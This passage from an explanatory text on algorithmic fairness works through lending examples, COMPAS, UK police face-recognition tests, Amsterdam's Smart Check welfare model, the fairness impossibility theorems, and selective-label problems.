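In the table of scores above, the lender treats people with equal scores equally, but the false positive rate is 30% in group A and 13.3% in group B. Of the 600 people in group B who would default, 468 have a score of 0.1. The lender refuses them all, which keeps the group's false positive rate low. Only 90 of the 400 defaulters in group A have that score. Suppose 400 of the people in group B who scored 0.1, 360 of whom would default, had never applied. The lender would make the same decision about everyone else,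 but group B's false positive rate would rise to 80 out of 240, or 33%. That is higher than group A's rate, although nobody would have been treated worse.

Forcing the rates to match can lead to strange decisions. To raise group B's false positive rate to 30%, the lender would have to approve everyone in the group who scored at least 0.3 and about 53 people who scored 0.1, while still refusing people in group A who scored 0.5. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, showed more generally that the best rule satisfying any one of several fairness measures applies a different threshold to each race.

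Corbett-Davies and Goel worked this out for violent crime in Broward County, where police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. They assumed that courts should detain anyone with at least a 25% risk, which means accepting four detentions to prevent one violent crime. To equalise false positive rates with the least overall loss, courts would have to detain white defendants with a risk of at least 17%, but Black defendants only if their risk was at least 31%. (The paper prints these two figures the other way round, but its discussion makes sense only if white defendants face the stricter rule.) Courts would then jail some low-risk white defendants unnecessarily and release some high-risk Black defendants. Since most violent crime happens between people who know each other, much of the harm from these releases would fall on Black communities.

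Hardt and colleagues had already defended separate thresholds on the grounds that they shift the burden of a model's uncertainty from the people being scored to the decision maker. If a lender's data doesn't distinguish well between good and bad borrowers in a small group, a single threshold may shut out many creditworthy members of the group. The lender loses little and has little reason to collect better data. Equal opportunity makes the lender approve as large a share of creditworthy people in that group as in others, even though this also lets in more defaulters. The lender can then reduce its losses by improving the model, which applicants cannot do.

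They used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 to estimate how much profit a lender would lose by meeting different fairness criteria, assuming it profits only from people with at least an 82% chance of avoiding default. With one threshold for all races, Black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify than their white or Asian counterparts. The single threshold earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, and thresholds that satisfied equal opportunity earned 92.8%. Equalized odds earned only 80.2%, because the lender must then classify every group as poorly as the one it predicts worst. Demographic parity earned 69.8%.

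The incentive argument is stronger for lending than for Broward County, where the model was no less accurate for Black defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel measured accuracy by how often a model ranks a random reoffender above a random person who doesn't reoffend. Their own model of violent crime did so 76% of the time for Black defendants and 75% for white defendants, yet the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. They could equalise the false positive rates by making the scores for Black defendants less accurate, until the ranking was right only 57% of the time. Checking only false positive rates would not reveal this loss of accuracy, but checking equalized odds would, because scores that are almost random flag reoffenders only slightly more often than other people.

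Because of inframarginality, ProPublica's error rates could not prove that COMPAS held Black defendants to a stricter standard. The gap could still do harm, since Black defendants who would not reoffend were much more likely to get a rating that could keep them in jail. A single threshold can also be unfair if the scores are unfair. In the example where everyone in group B scores 0.4, the lender applies one threshold to everybody and still refuses the entire group. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that calibrated scores can hide discrimination, and that different thresholds may be justified if, for example, detention does more social harm when the defendant is Black. An analyst who finds an error gap should therefore check calibration, especially near the threshold, and whether the model leaves out information that would separate good risks from bad ones within a group.

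### Face searches on the UK Police National Database

Differences in base rates can't explain every gap in false positives. In a laboratory test of face recognition, the testers decide how many searches have a correct answer, so a gap between groups is stronger evidence about the software.

British police search the Police National Database for the faces of unknown suspects about 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software compares an image, such as one from a security camera, with about 19 million custody photographs and gives each pair a similarity score. Its main setting is the face-match threshold, the score a photograph must reach to appear on the list of possible matches. A higher threshold removes wrong matches but loses some correct ones.

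The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies*, which the Home Office published in December 2025, tested the Cognitec software that police were using, but under controlled conditions rather than in live police searches. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, including actors and police cadets, and a database of about 180,000 images with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. The database included a photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches but not in another 3,914, so any match in the second group was false.

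The results depended heavily on the threshold:

| Threshold | Correct match found, everyone | False match, white | False match, Asian | False match, Black | False match, Black women | False match, Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

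At a threshold of 0.80, the gaps in false positives between white people and both Asian and Black people, and between Black women and Black men, were statistically significant. Almost all the false positives for Black people came from searches for women, which an analysis by race alone would have missed. Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminated false positives but opened a gap in true positives, with the software finding the correct person in 98% of searches for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people.

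A match at the same threshold also meant different things for different groups. If half of all searches were for people in the database, then at 0.80 about one in eleven searches for Black women that produced a match would be for someone who wasn't in it, compared with about one in a thousand for white women. An officer who trusted both matches equally would overestimate the evidence against Black women.

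A false match harms the person whose custody photograph appears on the list, not the unknown person in the search image. The two usually, but not always, belong to the same group. The laboratory therefore estimated who would appear at the top of the list if each group's share of police searches matched its share of arrests. At 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of the top wrong matches, although they account for about 1% of the arrests in the laboratory's figures. White men would make up 29% of the top wrong matches, although they account for 69% of the arrests.

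Police chiefs had known about the bias for more than a year before publication. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the laboratory's findings reached the chiefs in September 2024, and that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the month after issuing it.

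That fall doesn't show how many useful leads the police lost, because it combines correct matches with false ones. In the laboratory, even a threshold of 0.90 kept 92% of the correct matches, but most of the test photographs were of good quality. Blurred images from security cameras would probably score lower, so a high threshold might discard a larger share of the police's correct matches than it did in the laboratory.

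The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the reporters which threshold is now in use. The Home Office did say that, at the police's setting, the software finds the correct match in over 99% of searches where there is one. The laboratory's results suggest that this means a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the gaps in false matches are large. The department said the problem arose "in a limited set of circumstances".

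Its main defence was that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every possible match. The police reissued their guidance on these checks, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to investigate and bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test reports that the new algorithm can be highly accurate at settings with no significant differences between groups. Given what happened in 2024, the police's choice of settings matters as much as the software. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias.

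In March 2026 the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) revealed that Essex Police had paused a different kind of system, live face recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, describe a University of Cambridge study in which 188 actors walked past the force's cameras. The system correctly identified about half of the people on the watchlist, and it was significantly more likely to identify Black people than others. A correct match is a burden for someone the police want, so the group recognised more accurately was at a disadvantage. False matches were rare, but four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, while Black people made up a quarter of the participants. Essex Police later revised its procedures and said it was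 confident it could resume using the cameras.

Wilding and Booth also describe how police arrested a man for a burglary in a city 100 miles away that he had never visited, after software for searching stored images confused him with another man of South Asian heritage. On 4 November 2026 the government promised a law on police face recognition and a new independent oversight body, in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026).

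The inspectorate reported the following week that searches of stored images were still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage. Inspectors also found that some investigators did not know that a match is a lead rather than evidence, and that some did too little checking before acting on one. That weakens the Home Office's defence, which depends on officers catching the software's mistakes.

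## Why the group measures cannot all be satisfied

The lender in the loan example passes equal opportunity and predictive parity but fails demographic parity and equalized odds. The conflict with demographic parity arises because a lender must make some mistakes to approve equal shares of two groups with different base rates. The conflict between predictive parity and equalized odds is less obvious, since both seem to require that the model work equally well for everyone.

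### How base rates push error rates apart

Chouldechova (2017) explained this conflict with one equation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. The equation includes precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct. Predictive parity requires precision to be the same in every group.

The equation comes from counting people. Take a group of N people with base rate b, so that bN of them would repay. The lender approves bN × TPR of these, where TPR is the true positive rate. If its precision is q, then for every q approved people who repay, 1 − q default. The number of approved people who default is therefore bN × TPR × (1 − q)/q. Dividing this by the (1 − b)N people in the group who would default gives the false positive rate (FPR):

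FPR = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − q) / q] × TPR

In the loan example, precision and the true positive rate are both 80% in each group:

Group A: (0.6 / 0.4) × (0.2 / 0.8) × 0.8 = 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 30%

Group B: (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.2 / 0.8) × 0.8 = 0.67 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 13.3%

Only the first factor differs between the groups, and it depends only on the base rate, which the lender cannot change. The lender can only choose which measure differs between the groups. To raise group B's false positive rate to 30% without losing precision, it would need a true positive rate of 180%, which is impossible. It could instead lower group A's false positive rate to 13.3%, but at the same precision it would approve only 36% of the people in group A who would repay, compared with 80% in group B. Or it could make 100 more bad loans in group B, which would equalise both error rates but cut precision there to 64%.

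The same arithmetic applies to COMPAS, where the base rates were 51% and 39%. Chouldechova found unequal error rates at every cut-off that satisfied predictive parity, so no cut-off could have met both ProPublica's and Northpointe's criteria.

The equation allows an exception when none of the approved applicants would default, because (1 − q)/q is then zero, and so is the false positive rate in both groups, whatever the base rates. A very cautious lender might approve 300 of the 600 people in group A who would repay, 200 of the 400 in group B, and nobody else. It would satisfy equalized odds and predictive parity, but it would turn away half of the people who would repay. Its refusals would also be wrong more often in group A, where 43% of the people refused would have repaid, compared with 25% in group B.

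### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, closed this loophole with a theorem about scores, which covers refused applicants as well as approved ones. The theorem concerns three conditions. The first is strict calibration within groups, which requires each score to match the actual frequency of the outcome among the people in each group who receive it. The other two extend equalized odds from decisions to scores. People who would repay should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who would default. Kleinberg and his colleagues call these balance for the positive class and balance for the negative class.

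A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts every outcome perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The proof holds for any method of producing scores, so it applies to a loan officer's estimates as much as to a model's.

The proof is short. If 300 people score 0.9 and the score is calibrated, 270 of them repay, and their scores also add up to 270. Adding up every score in the group therefore gives the number of people who would repay, which means that the group's average score equals its base rate. If y is the average score of the people who would repay and x is the average score of those who would default, then:

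b × y + (1 − b) × x = b

which rearranges to:

x / (1 − y) = b / (1 − b)

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups, so the left side must be the same too. But the right side is 1.5 for group A and 0.67 for group B. The only exception is when y is 1 and x is 0, which makes the division undefined. This happens when prediction is perfect, so that everyone who would repay scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

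The lender's five-value scores, which are calibrated in both groups, show the imbalance. People who would repay have similar average scores, 0.72 in group A and 0.69 in group B, but people who would default average 0.42 in group A and only 0.21 in group B.

When the groups' base rates are equal, a lender can always meet the three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as their score, but that score can't tell good borrowers from bad ones. A more informative score may still fail to meet them. Requiring the conditions to hold only approximately helps little, because Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three only if its predictions are close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal.

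The theorem is about average scores, but people often take it to rule out more. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation*, a technical blog post, shows that decisions based on a score calibrated within groups can still have equal error rates. Suppose the lender scores 1,000 applicants in each group. In group A, 600 score 0.8 and 400 score 0.3. In group B, 500 score 0.64 and 500 score 0.16. If the scores are calibrated, approving everyone who scores above 0.5 gives a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 30% in both groups.

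The lender would satisfy both calibration and equalized odds, but not predictive parity. It would also make 180 bad loans in group B, up from 80 now. According to the post, such a match is unlikely in practice, because the model's trade-off between the two kinds of error has to be exactly the same in both groups. The only sure way to achieve that is to make the model worse for the group it predicts better.

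### How much imbalance is unavoidable

*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) gives an equation for how badly a given model has to fail, which the theorem does not provide. The equation applies to any score that is globally calibrated, meaning it matches the real frequency among all applicants together, though not necessarily within each group.

The lender's decisions can be turned into such a score by giving 0.8 to everyone approved and 0.2 to everyone refused. This score is globally calibrated because 800 of the 1,000 people approved would repay, as would 200 of the 1,000 refused. The identity involves two kinds of gap, each calculated as group B's value minus group A's.

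Miscalibration is the difference in repayment rates between groups with the same score, here group B's rate minus group A's. At a score of 0.8, the gap is zero because 80% repay in both groups. At 0.2, 13.3% would repay in group B and 30% in group A, a gap of −0.167. The weight on each gap is the share of all applicants with that score multiplied by both groups' shares of those applicants. Half of all applicants score 0.2, and 60% of those are in group B, so the weight is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12. The net miscalibration is therefore −0.167 × 0.12 = −0.020.

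Imbalance is the gap between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. Applicants who would repay have an average score of 0.68 in both groups. Those who would default average 0.28 in group B and 0.38 in group A, a gap of −0.10. The weight works as before and is again 0.12, so the net imbalance is −0.012.

The other side of the equation starts with the mean squared error, a standard measure of inaccuracy. It is the average, over everyone, of the squared difference between the score and the outcome, where repayment counts as 1 and default as 0. Here it is 0.16. The equation multiplies this error by the difference in group B's share between the two outcomes. Group B makes up 40% of the people who would repay and 60% of those who would default, so the difference is −0.2.

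net miscalibration + net imbalance = mean squared error × difference in group share

−0.020 − 0.012 = 0.16 × (−0.2) = −0.032

Elzayn and Goldin call the right side the total unfairness budget. Kleinberg's theorem follows from it. If miscalibration and imbalance are both zero everywhere, then either the error is zero or the base rates are equal, meaning that group B has the same share of both outcomes.

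The word "budget" could mislead here, because the two terms have the same sign but favour different groups. Refused applicants in group B repay less often than those in group A, so a shared score of 0.2 overstates group B's chance of repaying. The imbalance works against group B, because group B's defaulters get lower scores than group A's. The −0.032 is therefore not the total harm to group B. It does mean that if the lender removes the imbalance without improving its predictions, the scores will overstate group B's chance of repaying even more.

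The identity makes it possible to compare different scores for the same 2,000 applicants:

| Score | Mean squared error | Net miscalibration | Net imbalance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for everyone | 0.250 | −0.050 | 0 | −0.050 |
| 0.8 if approved, 0.2 if refused | 0.160 | −0.020 | −0.012 | −0.032 |
| The five-value score | 0.145 | 0 | −0.029 | −0.029 |
| Perfect prediction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

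The applicants determine the difference in group share, so only a change in accuracy can change the total, which is why Elzayn and Goldin describe accuracy and fairness as complements. This holds for the total but not for each measure separately. The five-value score is more accurate than the two-value score and has a smaller total, but its imbalance is more than twice as large because all of the total now falls on one side. A lender that cared mainly about balance would therefore do worse by its own standard if it switched to the five-value score.

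Elzayn and Goldin checked the identity on the COMPAS data and three other standard datasets. As they gave their models more information about each person, both the errors and the total shrank. The published methods they tried for making models fairer tended to reduce one kind of gap while increasing another, and usually reduced accuracy, which also increased the total. When the researchers penalised a model for imbalance in the positive class, the imbalance fell but miscalibration grew by more.

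Gaps in opposite directions cancel out, so a total near zero does not prove fairness. A score might overrate group B at the top of the scale and underrate it at the bottom, so that net miscalibration is zero even though the lender is misled about almost everyone. A model can improve on both terms without becoming more accurate only when the terms have opposite signs. For example, if miscalibration is −0.050 and imbalance is +0.018, the total is again −0.032, and the lender could in principle shrink both. An analyst should therefore report the gap at each score and each outcome as well as the net figures.

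The identity also depends on global calibration, which a model can lose as its applicants change. The impossibility is weaker when the outcome is an amount instead of a yes or no. Suppose a lender predicts what share of a loan each person will repay, and the shares are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Its model correctly identifies who will repay more than half, but nothing finer, so it gives those people a score of 0.75 and everyone else 0.25. If group B makes up 10% of the upper half and 90% of the lower half, but repayment shares within each half are distributed the same way in both groups, the score is both calibrated and balanced, even though the groups differ greatly on average and the predictions are rough.

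### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam ran into these conflicts when it tried to build a fair model for screening welfare applications. The city began designing the model, Smart Check, in 2019, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Smart Check scored each application on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56 for investigation. It did not use nationality, sex or age. Investigators could demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so a false positive meant a needless and intrusive investigation.

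The city let journalists examine the model. It ran their tests on its own data and gave them the counts of right and wrong predictions for each group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* used these counts to compare Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures. These are the results for the original model:

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
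|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who did not merit investigation (false positive rate) | 43.9% | 25.9% |

Three of the measures favour Dutch applicants, but the second favours non-Dutch applicants, because flags on non-Dutch applicants were right more often. Dividing the third row by the fourth gives the share of each group that did not merit investigation. The base rates of applicants who did merit it were therefore about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch applicants, as judged by the city's staff.

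The city chose to equalise the third measure, so that wrongful investigations would fall evenly on each group as a whole. It rejected the second because it thought that measure was about the model's efficiency, not its effect on vulnerable people. The third measure differs from the false positive rate because it divides by everyone in the group, including people who did merit investigation and so could not be wrongly flagged. For the same false positive rate, it is therefore lower in a group with a higher base rate. If the city had cut the non-Dutch figure to 13.7% to match the Dutch one, the false positive rate would still have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch applicants, so a non-Dutch applicant who did not merit investigation would have remained almost a third more likely to face one.

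To close the gap, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to people with a Western nationality who had merited investigation and people with a non-Western nationality who had not, and less weight to everyone else. This weakened the statistical link between non-Western nationality and suspicious applications, and the retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of both groups.

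Other gaps grew. Lighthouse Reports found a much larger difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in how often flags were wrong. Flags on non-Dutch applicants had already been right more often, and a model that flags fewer of them probably keeps the clearer cases. Full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and that gap also widened, although none of the city's changes were aimed at them.

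In mid-2023 the city tested the retrained model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people than the city had intended and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that merited investigation. The city ended the pilot that November. Its public *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register still includes the earlier finding that Smart Check treated groups more equally than city staff did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

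Nobody has fully explained the reversal. More than half of the cases in the training data had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. Lighthouse Reports suggests that this made the threshold too low, which would explain the extra flags but not why the bias changed direction. The new weights corrected for a pattern in past investigations, so they may have overcorrected if that pattern was weaker among ordinary applicants. Some of the change could also be chance, given the size of the pilot. Cancelling the pilot did not remove bias from the process, because the caseworkers who took over again were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, according to the Pulitzer Center.

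### Does improving one measure always worsen another?

The theorems prove that the gaps can't all be zero when base rates differ, but they don't rule out improving a bad model on every measure at once. Lighthouse Reports goes further than the theorems when it compares fairness to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another in that case.

Smart Check itself had room to narrow the gap between groups on four measures at once, without any change in the base rates. If a better model had made half as many mistakes of each kind in each group, the gap in flagging would have fallen from 18.5 to 15.6 percentage points, and the gap in how often flags were wrong from 6.3 to 1.1. The gap on the city's chosen measure would have fallen from 4.0 to 2.0, and the gap in false positive rates from 18.0 to 9.0.

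The claim is much closer to the truth for methods like reweighting, which change how a model treats each group without giving it better information. Elzayn and Goldin found the same pattern in experiments with other methods of this kind. Amsterdam could have tried to collect facts that better separated honest mistakes from serious ones, but that might have required a more intrusive application form, and such facts may not exist.

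### Hedden's argument from people, coins and rooms

If the measures cannot all hold, perhaps fairness does not require all of them. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that calibration within groups is the only one it might require.

He imagines people who each receive a coin at random. Each coin is biased and has a label giving its true chance of landing heads. Each person is then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm predicts whose coin will land heads. It uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

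Hedden's argument has two premises besides the example itself. One is that this algorithm is perfectly fair to people in both rooms. It ignores which room they are in, it uses the only relevant fact, and no other method could predict better. The other is that if a perfectly fair algorithm can violate a criterion, then fairness does not require that criterion. He then chooses coins for which the algorithm violates ten of the eleven criteria he considers, assuming that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels predict:

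| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 12 people at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 people at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads (base rate) | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| Average score, heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score, tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The base rates are equal, so they do not cause the gaps. The gaps arise because outcomes in room 1 are easier to predict than in room 2, where everyone has a coin that is close to even. Elzayn and Goldin's total is zero here because the imbalance among people with heads cancels the opposite imbalance among people with tails. Calibration is the only measure not ruled out, and Hedden gives a separate reason for keeping it. If a score of 0.7 meant different chances in different rooms, anyone using the scores would have to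 consider the room to interpret them correctly.

The logic is sound because one fair counterexample shows that a criterion isn't strictly necessary for fairness. It is less clear how much this helps someone with a real log. If these 40 people went into the rooms at random, the clear cases and the close ones would almost never separate this completely, although smaller gaps would be common. With 20,000 people in each room, the rooms would be almost identical and the gaps would nearly vanish. A large, lasting gap between real groups therefore needs an explanation other than chance. Hedden accepts that his example is unrealistic and that a gap can be evidence of unfairness, though not unfair in itself.

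A more serious difficulty is that people, unlike Hedden's coins, don't come with labels. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a reply to Hedden by four researchers, who argue that morally distinct kinds of prediction need different fairness constraints. A coin's label describes only that coin, but a lender has to estimate an applicant's chance of repaying from what other people with similar records did, and the lender also chooses which records to collect.

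Suppose the coins in room 2 were as lopsided as those in room 1, but someone had smudged their labels, so the algorithm could only sort people into two rough groups averaging 0.6 and 0.4. The figures for room 2 would be the same as before, and the scores would still be calibrated, but people there would now suffer more errors than those in room 1 because of the smudging. An auditor who saw only the outputs could not tell the two cases apart. Hedden can reply that he never claimed calibration was sufficient for fairness, which may also have requirements about how an algorithm works. But then an unequal error rate is one of the few signs in the log that such a requirement might have been broken.

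Hedden argues that the coin-prediction algorithm would stay fair even if people won or lost money on its predictions, in answer to the possible objection that it is fair only because nothing depends on it. He adds that any injustice in real cases may lie in society or in what institutions do with the scores. Chouldechova shows how harm arises when a court gives the maximum penalty to everyone rated high risk and the minimum to everyone else. Non-reoffenders in the group with the higher false positive rate then receive a higher average penalty than non-reoffenders in the other group. The extra penalty equals the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. With a gap of 20 percentage points and a difference of ten months, it averages two months per person.

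Hedden would rather change the penalties, use different thresholds for different groups, or reduce the underlying inequality than alter the predictions. He acknowledges that a model's designers often lack the power to make some of these changes. He also thinks there is sometimes good reason to change or abandon a model that is fair in itself, if using it unavoidably harms a disadvantaged group. In practice, he is therefore closer to his critics than his main thesis suggests.

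*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that calibration isn't necessary for fairness either. People don't regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and the paper argues that there is no reason to judge algorithms differently. On this view, it can be acceptable to correct a model's predictions afterwards to offset unequal false positive rates.

Calibration can also conflict with ignoring group membership. In Hedden's example, unlabelled coins are split between two rooms. Every coin in one room has a 10% chance of landing heads, and every coin in the other has a 30% chance. The scores can be calibrated for both rooms only if they depend on which room a coin is in, which Hedden would accept. A lender that used race or sex this way could be breaking the law.

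Calibration between two groups also does not guarantee that a score means the same thing for everyone. Applicants also differ by sex, age and address, and a score that is calibrated between groups A and B can still be too high or too low, on average, for women or young people. The lender could check more groups, but it cannot require calibration for every possible set of applicants. One such set is the applicants who scored 0.7 and then defaulted, whose repayment rate is zero. Only a perfect model could be calibrated for every set.

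## When the recorded outcome is missing or wrong

Error rates, predictive parity and calibration all compare a model's predictions with the outcomes in the log. The loan example assumes that the log holds the right outcome for everyone, including people the lender refused. Real logs rarely do, because an organisation may record something other than what it cares about, see outcomes only for the people it selected, or look harder for bad outcomes in one group than in another.

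### A health algorithm that predicted cost

US health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and more appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used algorithms. They obtained scores, insurance claims and health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm scored patients using the previous year's claims, but not their race. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

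Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The gap arose because the developer built the algorithm to predict medical spending as a stand-in for medical need. Spending on Black patients was $1,801 a year lower than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. An accurate prediction of spending therefore underestimates how ill Black patients are.

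The algorithm would have passed a calibration check against spending. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. At the median score, they averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. The researchers found the problem only because they had health records to compare with the scores.

Comparing selection rates would not have revealed the bias either. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off, so the algorithm selected them at about 1.6 times the rate of white patients. But they were also sicker on average, and an algorithm that treated equally sick patients alike would have selected them even more often.

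To estimate how much more often, the researchers simulated replacing white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation doesn't show that a closer measure of need would have produced this increase, although Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, write that it would have. The simulation used patients' actual illness, information no model has in advance. It also added only Black patients, leaving out equally ill white patients whom the algorithm had missed.

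The researchers also trained new models on different targets, which gives a more realistic estimate. These are the results for patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores:

| Target | Black share of top group | Share of all costs in top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
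| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Doctors' judgement made much less difference. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, and the figure would have been 18.3% if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers tried a target that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%. Ragnedda and Ruiu are right to argue more broadly that auditors should ask who chose the target and why, because checking predictions against the same target can't show that it was the wrong one.

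### Outcomes the lender never sees

Even a lender that records the right outcome sees it only for the people it approves. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. In the loan example, the lender sees 480 borrowers repay in group A and 320 in group B. That is 80% of those approved in each group, so it can confirm predictive parity. But it can't see that 120 of the people it refused in group A and 80 in group B would have repaid, so it can't calculate the true positive rates.

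Leaving out the refused applicants, which *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls the naive approach, doesn't help. Here it would give a true positive rate of 100% in both groups, since the lender approved everyone who remains in the data. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that testing a new credit model on past borrowers overstates its performance, because they are the applicants whom an earlier model rated safest.

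The log still limits the possible true positive rates. If none of the 400 people refused in group A would have repaid, the group's rate is 100%. If all of them would have repaid, it is 480 out of 880, or 55%. The range for group B is 35% to 100%. The lender's records are therefore consistent with equal opportunity and with a large gap in either direction.

Fraud checks have the same problem in reverse, because staff investigate the people a model flags and learn little about the rest. DWP could calculate both of the rates it compared without knowing the outcomes for unflagged claimants.

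The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that figures based on observed outcomes may overstate accuracy, and that the required documentation may leave out the cases that matter most.

### What it costs to find out

The simplest remedy is to predict the missing outcomes from those of approved applicants with similar records. This works only if approved and refused applicants with the same record would repay equally often. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of staff who refuse an applicant with a good score because of a court judgment for debt. If the records don't include the judgment, the predictions will overestimate how often refused applicants would have repaid.

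In the loan example, nobody who scores below 0.6 gets a loan, so the lender has no repayment data on similar applicants. The standard corrections assume that every case has some real chance of getting an outcome, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) objects that this assumption fails in situations like this one. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes one proposed solution, which is to assume a bad outcome wherever several experts consistently reject a case. But if the experts share a prejudice, the auditor will then judge the model against assumed outcomes that reflect it.

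A lender can estimate how many refused applicants would have repaid by approving some of them at random. Suppose it approves one in ten of the people it would normally refuse. In group A, 12 of 40 repay, and in group B, 8 of 60 do. Multiplying by ten gives estimates of 120 and 80 wrongly refused applicants, and true positive rates of 80% in both groups.

The experiment adds 20 good loans and 80 defaults. If a default costs 1.5 times what a repaid loan earns, the lender loses a fifth of its usual profit, and 80 people end up with debts they can't repay. The estimate is also imprecise, because with only 60 trial loans in group B, the true positive rate there could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 90%. A court would risk much more serious harm, since it would have to release defendants it considered dangerous. Few lenders collect such data, but Kozodoi and colleagues had a sample of randomly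 approved loans. They found that filling in refused applicants' outcomes improved credit models only modestly, while using a better evaluation method to set approval rates raised profit by about 8%.

Where people make the decisions, an auditor can instead use differences in how lenient they are. Suppose two loan officers each see 1,000 comparable applicants from each group. One approves everyone the model would score at 0.5 or more, and the other approves everyone it would score at 0.3 or more. In group A, the stricter officer approves 700 people, of whom 75.7% repay, and the more lenient one approves 900, of whom 65.6% repay. Extending a straight line through these two points suggests that if an officer approved all 1,000, 60.5% would repay, close to the true base rate of 60%. The model approves 480 of these roughly 605 repayers, a true positive rate of 79%.

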